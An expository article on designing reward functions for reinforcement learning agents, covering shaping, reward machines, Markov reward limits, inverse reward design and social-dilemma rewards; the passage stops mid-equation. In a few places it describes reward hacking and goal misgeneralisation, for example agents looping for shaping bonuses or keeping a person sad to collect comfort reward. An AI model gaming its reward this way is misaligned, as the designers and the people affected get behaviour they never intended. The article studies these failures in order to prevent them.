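# Compact Reward Functions and Learned Social Drives: How a Few Reward Terms Might Produce Prosocial and Norm-Following Agents

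## Reward functions, learned values and compact specification

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical score for how well it is doing, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that behavior that tended to raise the score becomes more likely. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Programmers often write it by hand, and it is usually a tiny part of the code. Researchers do not yet know whether a few hand-written terms in this function could produce an agent that helps people, cooperates and follows shared rules, as some believe inborn drives do in humans.

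### The learning loop and the learned value function

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Knox illustrates this in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with a grid, where the state is the agent's cell and the actions are moves in the four cardinal directions. In a board game, the state is the arrangement of the pieces and an action is a legal move.

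What the agent learns to maximise is the sum of its rewards over time, normally with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten extra steps of delay shrink a reward to about 35% of its weight. The discount factor is therefore part of the specification too, because an agent with a low one will neglect harms that take many steps to appear. Knox lists discounting among the ways a reward design can go wrong.

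The set-up assumes that any goal can be expressed as maximising a reward signal, an assumption known as the reward hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. They would drop the other two entirely, but ask only for a more nuanced treatment of this one.

Rewards often come late. A driver who turns right on Main Street reaches the restaurant several turns later, and somehow has to connect the meal with that first turn (the example comes from *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*). The standard solution is a value function, $V(s)$, the agent's learned estimate of the return it can expect from state $s$. A common way to learn it is temporal-difference learning, which compares the estimates at neighbouring steps:

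$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If $\delta_t$ is positive, things have turned out better than expected, and the algorithm raises its estimate of the earlier state's value. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that this lets an agent learn even on steps that bring no reward, because a sudden rise in estimated value shows that the preceding states were undervalued.

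Many agents have an actor, which proposes actions or plans, and a critic, which is the value function. In a version that plans ahead, the actor proposes a plan, a learned model of the world predicts the result, and the critic scores that prediction. The agent carries out the plan if the score is high enough. The reward function is used only after the real outcome arrives, when the learning algorithm uses the reward to correct the critic. The agent therefore chooses by what it has learned to expect, which can differ from what the reward function would return. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Human preferences as RL critic values* gives the example of heroin. His reward circuitry would rate the drug very highly if he took it, but he doesn't want it, and someone who extracted only that circuitry from his brain would not learn this. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a learned goal departs from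 the reward in new situations, also arises from this difference between learned values and reward.

Still, the reward function greatly affects what an agent learns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes (2025) considers AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two rewards were swapped and the program retrained, it would get better and better at losing. If the original became superhuman at Othello, the new one should become superhuman at "Anti-Othello", a different game with its own strategy. This is a thought experiment, but its conclusion is fairly safe because nothing else in the learning algorithm favours winning.

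Reward functions are easy to misspecify. Gureckis Lab's *Intro to RL*, a teaching page, suggests a reward "inversely proportional to the battery reading" to keep a robot's battery from running down. Taken literally, that formula gives the robot the most reward when its battery is nearly flat.

### What counts as compact

AlphaZero's reward can be specified with two numbers because the rules of the game determine who has won. No comparable rules determine whether social behaviour has succeeded. Judging whether a reward function is compact requires counting everything the designer must supply: the terms, the parameters that weight them, and the detectors that measure what the terms refer to.

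Take a game in which each of two players may pay 2 coins to give the other 3. Keeping the coins is always better for oneself, by 2 coins, so two selfish players both keep them and end with nothing gained. Had both paid, each would have gained 1. Such a game is a social dilemma. Now give player 1 the reward

$$R_1 = r_1 + w\,r_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the players' own payoffs. Paying now changes player 1's reward by $-2 + 3w$, so the agent should learn to pay whenever $w$ is above two thirds. That is two terms and one parameter, and the behaviour flips.

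The formula is cheap only because $r_2$ sits in the simulator's memory, where the reward function can read it. "Reward the other person's happiness" is just as short on paper, but the designer must then build something that measures happiness from faces, voices or words, and every error in that instrument becomes part of what the agent is rewarded for. Byrnes has a sharper example. A penalty for lying sounds good and a penalty for getting caught lying sounds bad, yet in practice they are the same penalty, because the reward function can respond only to lies that something detects. (Reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designer did not want, often exploits exactly this kind of shortfall.)

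Two other ways of specifying reward are not compact in this sense. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers infer a reward model from people's preference judgments and use it to fine-tune a network they have already trained. Nobody writes down the terms of this reward, which are implicit in the ratings and the reward model's weights. Developers can also state goals in words. A reader replying to Byrnes points out that some language models get their training signal from a written specification or "constitution", which another language model interprets. The document might fit on a page, but what it rewards depends on everything the interpreting model has learned about language. Some rewards are only partly compact. If a two-term formula uses a trained classifier as one of its detectors,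 the terms are compact but the detector isn't, and a fair description has to include both facts.

### Innate drives as a reward function

The main reason to think a few social reward terms might produce prosocial agents is a biological parallel. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds that the human brain also runs on a reward function, made up of innate drives such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good", and probably dozens more. *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes these drives from desires. A drive is a genetically specified circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and it may not correspond to any familiar concept. A desire is a learned concept, such as world peace or a nap, that was active just before a reward and has come to seem good in itself. Desires fade if they stop predicting reward. Byrnes uses "reward" to mean a signal inside the brain, so cheese is not itself a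 reward, though eating it triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse.

*Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of Byrnes's series on the safety of brain-like AI, puts drives and desires in different parts of the brain. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch in this way. Among other things, it sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes suggests that squirrels and humans may have broadly similar learning algorithms in the cortex and grow up wanting different things because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

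Evolution faces an acute form of the detector problem. A mouse should flee from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise that shape, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it, so it cannot wire those neurons to an escape reflex. Byrnes argues that this is why the brain has a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem. Abstract ideas like debt or popularity are even harder to detect, because the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to them.

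Learning can greatly extend the range of things a small set of detectors responds to. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* discusses animals that lack a particular vitamin. They seem not to need an inborn taste for each food that contains it, because they learn to associate the food's flavour with the improvement in their bodily state some time after eating it. Byrnes proposes another mechanism, absent from most artificial agents, in which learned predictors feed into the reward function itself. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not one for having good reason to believe that a spider is hiding nearby. If a predictor trained on visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, the thought alone triggers actual negative reward, which closing one's eyes does not stop.

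None of this shows that the brain's reward function is short. Chen and Macosko argue nearly the opposite in a review article that has not been peer-reviewed. Recent atlases of the mouse brain identify thousands of types of neuron, with the greatest diversity in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex repeats much the same types. They take this as a sign of a "high-dimensional" reward function with a long list of special cases, and suggest that AI alignment may suffer from objectives that are too simple. They credit Byrnes with the idea of the two subsystems, so their paper is not independent support for it. Their count also covers everything these regions do, including swallowing, breathing and temperature control, so it doesn't show how many of the cell types matter for compassion. Byrnes hypothesizes that one small circuit accounts for much of human compassion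 and norm-following, and he grants that there was no reason in advance to think this likely.

### Is the brain a reinforcement learner?

In replies under his call for a new field, Byrnes describes the idea that the brain does reinforcement learning as "definitely controversial". He thinks much of the disagreement is over definitions. In his view, the brain doesn't use the algorithms that current AI papers call reinforcement learning. But if the term covers anything resembling Thorndike's law of effect, the psychological principle that animals repeat what has worked out well for them, then AI borrowed it from psychology.

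The best-known evidence comes from dopamine neurons, whose bursts of activity closely resemble the error term $\delta_t$. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call this one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Dopamine neurons vary, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* notes a continuing debate over how far the match generalises. Researchers also haven't settled how the brain keeps track of the delay between an action and its reward. For designing reward functions, the findings are limited in a more basic way, because they concern how a reward signal updates what an animal has learned, and we learn little from them about what triggers the signal. In the classic experiments, the experimenter controlled the reward, which was a drop of liquid or a piece of food, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) warns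 that the brain's true reward function differs from this in important ways.

Some researchers would replace reward with feeling. Amitai Shenhav of UC Berkeley argues that people act because they expect to feel better, or to avoid feeling worse, and that goals emerge from this. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026) reports a discussion in which Rosa Cao asked whether this was reinforcement learning under a different name. Sennesh and Ramstead's *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (2025) similarly recasts goals and values as "affective taxis". In biology, taxis is movement toward or away from a stimulus. It isn't obvious that these views would change what a designer does, since somebody would still have to specify what makes the agent feel better.

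The dispute over learning from scratch seems more consequential. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes names Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby among his likely opponents, who think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If they are right, copying the human reward function into a blank learner would leave out whatever those modules contribute, and a handful of social terms might produce nothing like human compassion. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning algorithms do not develop prosocial motives on their own. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, would make random moves forever if its reward were zero at every step. That shows a blank learner needs some reward, but the modularity camp denies that the cortex is blank. His stronger argument is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate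 parenting and sociality, just as they have for aggression.

Byrnes wants reward function design to become a research field. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on maximising it, and that neuroscientists interested in AI neglect the hypothalamus in much the same way. He doesn't claim to know the right function, and thinks it would also be useful to prove that none exists. He is hopeful because, as he writes in *Reward Function Design* (2025), human social instincts seem to be an existence proof of a reward function that doesn't produce ruthless agents. The proof is incomplete, since high-functioning sociopaths understand ethics well and aren't moved by it. Byrnes cites them as evidence that general intelligence doesn't require these instincts, so developers could build a capable agent without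 them. He assumes that AI will turn back from language models toward reinforcement learning agents. The reader who raised the written specifications thinks the need for this research is wider, since developers also tune language models by reinforcement learning and rarely compare different reward functions when they do.

### Four kinds of social behaviour

Byrnes writes that the human reward function produces, at least sometimes, "compassion, norm-following, and so on". The phrase covers behaviours that can occur separately, as the coin game shows. If only one player can pay, paying is helping, because the other player gains and can give nothing back. If both can pay, paying is cooperation in a social dilemma. Suppose the group also has a rule that players pay only in even-numbered rounds. Norm-following then means paying in those rounds and keeping one's coins in the others, and norm enforcement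 means fining a player who breaks the rule.

An agent with the reward $r_1 + w\,r_2$ and a large enough $w$ will help and cooperate, but it will break the rule in every odd round because paying still helps the other player. A second agent, which has no interest in anyone else's coins and loses 5 coins whenever it breaks the rule, will follow the rule because paying 2 is cheaper than losing 5, but it will help nobody once the fines stop. A third agent might earn a bonus for each fine it hands out and still break the rule whenever that increases its reward. A high total of coins across the group is therefore evidence of helping or cooperation, but it gives no information about whether the agents would keep a rule that cost the group coins, or punish anyone for breaking it.

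## How a short reward function is written, and what it cannot express

The reward $r_1 + w\,r_2$ works in the coin game because both payoffs arrive on the same step as the decision to pay. Most social situations are different, because the benefit of helping may appear much later and whether an act breaks a rule often depends on what happened before it. Several methods keep the written part of a reward short in such cases, but each requires the designer to supply something else, and what the designer supplies matters a good deal for social behavior.

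### Hints that leave the goal unchanged

Suppose an agent loses 1 point on every step and gains 100 when it reaches a goal. At first it moves at random, so it may take a long time to reach the goal. Designers therefore often add a bonus for progress, which is called reward shaping. When Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle in 1998, they rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

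Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a slide presentation, reproduces the error on a few squares, with a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. In the simplest loop, one step forward and one step back, the agent earns

$$(-1 + 3) + (-1) = +1$$

Without discounting, a few hundred of these round trips are worth more than the goal, and the agent can go on making them forever.

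The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential on each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let the potential be −3 for each square of distance from the goal, with $\gamma = 1$. A step forward still earns 3, but a step back now costs 3:

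$$(-1 + 3) + (-1 - 3) = -2$$

That is exactly what the round trip cost before anyone added a bonus. The same thing happens on every path. Adding up the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps gives

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle of the sum is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of its starting state. The last term shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer if $\gamma$ is below 1, and in a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The bonuses therefore change the total for every policy (every rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. As Klassen notes, nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

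Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In the undiscounted case, the bonuses around any cycle must sum to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

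The designer therefore supplies a rough estimate of how well things are going in each state. The ideal potential would be the optimal value function, but a designer who had that would already have solved the task. In one of Ng and colleagues' test grids, moves succeeded 80% of the time, so they set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates, so this kind of shaping amounts to a head start. The head start may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed on a humanoid robot, though the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better than ordinary bonuses did.

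The guarantee also limits what potential-based hints can do. A player rewarded only with $r_1$ does best by keeping its coins, and adding such a hint will never change that. Adding the term $w\,r_2$ can, which is why it is included. Anyone who writes a social reward has to decide whether each term is a hint about how to reach the goal or part of the goal.

### Rules that depend on what happened before

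A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The coin game's rule, to pay only in even-numbered rounds, fits this definition only if the state includes the round number. Many social rules also need the state to include a little information about the past.

Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use a finite state machine to specify rewards. The machine is a diagram with a fixed number of conditions and arrows between them. As *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) explains, a labelling function reports which events have occurred at each step. These events move the machine along an arrow, and its current condition determines which reward function applies. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office. The agent earns nothing in the machine's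 starting condition, but picking up the mail moves the machine to a second condition, so the agent has to fetch the mail before it can earn anything for delivering it.

Turn-taking needs little more. Imagine two robots that share one charger, and a machine that rewards one of them, "the agent":

| Condition of the machine | Event | Reward | Next condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's turn | The agent charges | +1 | Other's turn |
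| Other's turn | The other robot charges | 0 | Agent's turn |
| Other's turn | The agent charges | −5 | Game over |

Any other event earns 0 and leaves the machine in the same state, and after "game over" there is no more reward. This follows the pattern "first A, then B, never C". Plugging in earns 1 or loses 5 depending on who went last, and no reward based only on the robots' positions and batteries could distinguish the two cases. If the agent can observe the machine's state as well as the world, the reward is Markov again. Ng and colleagues similarly included the flags collected so far in the state, for a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order.

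Toro Icarte and Klassen also had a practical reason for showing the reward machine to the agent. Most learning algorithms treat the reward function as a black box, even though someone had to program it. An agent that can see the machine can split the task into stages and use a single experience to work out what it would have earned if the machine had been in a different state. In their experiments, agents with this access learned faster and ended up with better policies.

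The charger machine fails easily. If the other robot runs out of battery in a corridor, its turn never ends and the agent waits forever. The designer can add an event for "the other robot can't come" and another for emergencies, but human turn-taking probably has dozens of such exceptions. Reward machines also have only the expressive power of regular languages, so they can handle sequences, loops and conditions but can't count past a fixed limit. "Repay every favour, however many you owe" would need a separate condition for each possible number of debts. The labelling function's detectors also count toward the length, and an event like "the agent insulted someone" would need a detector far bigger than the machine.

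### Searching for the reward

Designers can also give up on working out the right reward and search for it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward problem as follows. Take a particular learning agent, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function $F$ that scores the agent's whole life history $h$ by the designer's own standard. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner ends up with the best average score:

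$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

It seems obvious that the best reward should be the fitness measure itself, but it usually wasn't in their experiments. In the world they call Hungry-Thirsty, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, but only works when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of steps without hunger, and water counts for nothing. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned four numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The winner was:

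| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

When the agent is hungry, this reward gives it 0.04 less per step if it is also thirsty. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward had some penalty for thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a lot. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent stayed near the water and didn't eat enough. A function that rewarded only relief from hunger did very badly.

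A small penalty for thirst helps because the learner has only 75,000 steps to live and a simple learning rule. A learner with unlimited time wouldn't need the penalty. If only eating is rewarded, the learner gets no feedback until it has happened to drink, cross the grid and eat in time. The penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately.

In a second world, the agent developed something like curiosity. Food was kept in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it on the step right after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent spent its early life opening boxes for no benefit and was ready when food appeared.

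This search is an attractive model of evolution, with fitness standing for reproductive success and the reward function for innate drives. The search builds into the reward what is true in every environment, such as that water helps, while each agent's value function learns what varies, such as where the water is. This is close to Byrnes's division between drives and desires. Singh and colleagues selected rewards externally, by exhaustive search. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents instead inherit a reward function from a parent, with mutations, and die of hunger or old age, so selection happens without a central evaluator. The same kind of search can be run on social reward terms.

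The parallel with evolution should offer only limited reassurance. Evolution selected for reproductive success, not kindness. If it gave humans a drive to help, it did so because helping others helped our ancestors reproduce, and the drive may extend only to the kinds of helping that had this effect. A designer can choose a better measure, but must be able to score an agent's entire lifetime by it. It is easy to count the steps an agent spends without hunger, but much less clear what to count for compassion.

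### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) therefore calls the written function a proxy and treats it as evidence about a true reward that the designer knows only implicitly. The agent infers what the true reward might be from the proxy and the environment for which the designer wrote it.

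The inference needs a model of how designers behave. The assumption is that they tend to write proxies that lead to good behavior in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) states it for a set of environments; for a single environment $M$ it reads

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\big[\beta\, R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde{w}})\big]$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights in the written reward, $w^*$ for the true weights, and $\xi_{\tilde{w}}$ for what an agent does in $M$ when it optimises the written reward. The parameter $\beta$ measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

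A designer gives a tidying robot the reward "+5 for each object put away" and tests it in flats without animals. The robot's first real home has a cat asleep on the sofa. Taken literally, the reward gives the robot 5 points for putting the cat in a cupboard. But the robot would have behaved identically in the test flats whether the true reward for that act was +5, 0 or −1,000, so the written reward is no evidence for any one of these values over the others. A robot that recognises this and avoids outcomes of uncertain value leaves the cat alone. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that reward hacking declined in the original experiments with this approach.

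An agent that avoids whatever its designer didn't anticipate, even a new kind of cushion, will be safe but not very helpful, since people often most need help in unfamiliar situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* tries to reduce the problem by having the system propose new environments to the designer, who then writes a reward for each.

The written reward function can stay as short as before, but the designer now has to supply a model of the environment and a set of candidate true rewards with prior probabilities. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says it assumes nothing about that set except that Bayesian inference over it is feasible. In practice, an adequate set is hard to supply. If no candidate has a term that distinguishes cats from cushions, for example, the robot can't consider that the true reward might treat them differently.

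### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

So far the trouble has been finding the right reward. For some tasks there isn't one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the reward hypothesis by separating what a designer wants from the reward that conveys it. They consider three ways to state a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. All of these should have equally high value, and every other policy should have less.
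- A partial ordering of policies, for instance some great, some good and some to avoid, with the designer indifferent about the rest.
- A partial ordering of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions. An example is to prefer reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty.

For each of the three, they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works.

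One of their counterexamples has just two states and two actions, and translates into a familiar convention. A car drives along two stretches of road, one after the other, and on each it can keep left or right. The designer doesn't care which side it picks, provided it stays on the same side. The acceptable policies are left-left and right-right. Let the reward be $a$ for left and $b$ for right on the first stretch, and $c$ for left and $d$ for right on the second. (Any discount can go into $c$ and $d$.) The four policies are then worth:

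| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Left, left | $a + c$ |
| Right, right | $b + d$ |
| Left, right | $a + d$ |
| Right, left | $b + c$ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to $a+b+c+d$, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of numbers can make each acceptable policy worth more than each unacceptable one. The designer can reward driving on the left, but that is a different rule.

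*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. A set of policies can be exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state, with every combination allowed. A convention that permits any choice as long as it is consistent doesn't meet this condition. Markov rewards also can't require fairness by lottery. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if mixing is optimal, always playing rock is too.

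A reward function can handle the car example if the state records which side the car chose first, as a reward machine with a condition for each side would. The theorem is therefore largely about what information the reward function is given. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) offers another solution, a reward with several dimensions instead of one number, which can pick out any set of deterministic policies. Single-number rewards also fail outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting such a reward could not express some of the sets. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Random tasks aren't much like human norms, so the exact shares are weak evidence about social rewards.

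Another of their theorems seems more troubling for a compact social reward. Even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. A designer who can write a reward for "be considerate" in each household therefore can't assume that one short reward would express it in every household.

For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It solves a set of linear inequalities that require each good policy to be worth more than the policies that differ from it by one action. This assumes that the designer can list the acceptable policies and knows the environment completely. The resulting reward function assigns a number to each situation, and these numbers may not follow any short formula.

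### How well people write rewards in practice

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Driving is a useful case because it involves many norms and affects other people's interests.

One check tested whether a reward function ranks outcomes as any sensible person would. It compared a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with leaving the car parked. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten detailed cases, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the drive with the crash higher.

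Another check is to calculate how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked. Suppose staying parked is worth 0, a successful 10 km trip is worth +10, and a trip with a crash halfway is worth −90. Driving and parking then have the same expected value when nine trips in ten succeed, since $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 90 = 0$. That is one crash per 95 km. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published rewards and compared the results with human accident rates. Even under the strictest reward, driving would score as well as parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

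One argument for such lenient rewards is that, with a harsh penalty for crashing, a beginner may learn that never moving is safest. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer should fix the true penalty first and then phase it in during training, as a temporary form of shaping. Few designers seem to separate the true reward from shaping in this way. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the middle of the lane or for not changing lanes. Eight of those were among the ten cases examined in detail, and none of the eight stated which part of the reward was the real goal and which was there to guide learning.

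Knox and colleagues endorse the usual advice to reward outcomes, not ways of achieving them. This advice is harder to apply to norms, because how an agent acts can be what the designer wants. For example, Knox and colleagues classify a reward for avoiding the oncoming lane as shaping, because avoiding it is a means to driving well. But they also list obeying the law among the things a driving reward might measure, and the law requires drivers to keep to their own side.

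All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a version of Hungry-Thirsty. Participants had to choose the four numbers in the reward, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings.

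Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. This is good evidence for the premise of inverse reward design, that a written reward is reliable only in the situations its author had in mind.

The most common mistake was to use the reward to rate how good each state is. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1.0 for both. These numbers seem to rank the states reasonably, but the agent adds up its rewards, so its best policy is to stand by the water and drink forever, collecting the 0.3 and never risking the long thirsty walk back from the food. Only 30% of participants said anything to suggest they were thinking about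 accumulation. Someone writing a social reward could easily make the same mistake and give an agent a small reward for each moment spent with a person who is sad but comforted, which would give the agent a reason to keep the person sad.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function that works well for one learner can work badly for another. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions at different discount factors, and the ranking of the functions at 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. The study covers only one small world, so these figures may not carry over to others. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a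 human drive could be copied into a machine unchanged, since a reward function that works well with the brain's learning algorithm might work badly with a different one.

Checking a reward function after it is written remains hard. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, and it describes at least one of those checks as impractical for a domain as complex as driving.

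### Reward code written by language models

A language model can replace the expert who writes reward functions by trial and error. Given a task description and the simulator's code, it writes a reward function as a program. The system trains an agent with that program and returns the scores to the model, which revises the program. This is Singh and colleagues' search with a better source of candidates, because the model isn't restricted to four numbers and can write conditions and memory like those in a reward machine.

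The main change is that trying a reward takes little effort. That should help with mistakes that show up in the scores, like the agent that never stops drinking. It should help less with overfitting, because a loop that keeps whatever scored best with one learner selects rewards as Booth and colleagues' participants did, but with many more attempts. Testing each candidate with several algorithms and layouts would be a sensible precaution. The loop also doesn't favour short rewards unless the designer asks for them. A long program with twenty weighted terms is harder for a person to check than four numbers, and 16 of 30 trained people got the four numbers wrong.

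The designer also has to supply the score that the loop optimizes, and for compassion or norm-following, somebody would have to write that score first. If people rated the trained agents' behavior instead, the standard would remain implicit in their ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

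## Rewards for fairness and for influence in group dilemmas

Researchers studying social reward terms in settings more complex than the coin game mostly use two simulated worlds, Cleanup and Harvest, where agents must first learn what counts as helping. Several short terms have raised cooperation in these worlds, but a term that works well in one often has little effect in the other.

### Two worlds that defeat selfish learners

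*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules of both games. Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only the 15 × 15 squares around it. Eating an apple earns 1 point. An agent can also fine another with a beam, in which case the agent loses 1 point and its target loses 50.

In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and past a certain level no apples grow in a field elsewhere on the map. Each episode begins with the waste just past that level, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no points and takes an agent away from the field, so each agent would do best to stay among the apples while others clean.

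In Harvest, the apples are there from the start, but agents can deplete them by eating too fast. An empty spot regrows an apple with a probability of 0.05 per step if at least three apples remain within two squares, 0.005 if only one remains, and zero if none do. An area that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends.

Selfish agents do badly partly because an agent that holds back leaves more apples for the others. Delay further weakens the incentive to hold back. A spot with one apple nearby takes 200 steps to regrow on average, and with a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 200 steps away is worth about 13% of an apple now. The agent also has to learn that a patch is bare because of what it ate long before.

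To check that these worlds are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or free-ride, for instance by disabling their ability to clean, and compared the payoffs. Agents could gain by defecting, but all of them did better when everyone cooperated than when nobody did. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) report in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* that learners rewarded only for their own apples did badly, as these payoffs suggest, with group totals of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. A group in Harvest gets about 400 if it eats everything as fast as it can.

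### Adding a share of others' payoffs

The coin game's social term was a share of the other player's payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, write the same idea as

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)\,R_i + \alpha\,R_j$$

where $R_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $R_j$ is its partner's, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for a selfish agent through 0.5 for one that counts both equally. (The coin game's threshold of $w = 2/3$ corresponds to $\alpha = 0.4$.)

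They tested it in stag hunts. Two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Foraging always pays 1, hunting together pays 2 each, and anyone who hunts alone gets gored. This is easier than the coin game, because a player whose partner hunts does best to hunt too. The difficulty is doubt about the partner. Suppose hunting alone pays −2, and let $p$ be the probability that the partner hunts. A selfish player should hunt if

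$$2p - 2(1-p) \ge 1$$

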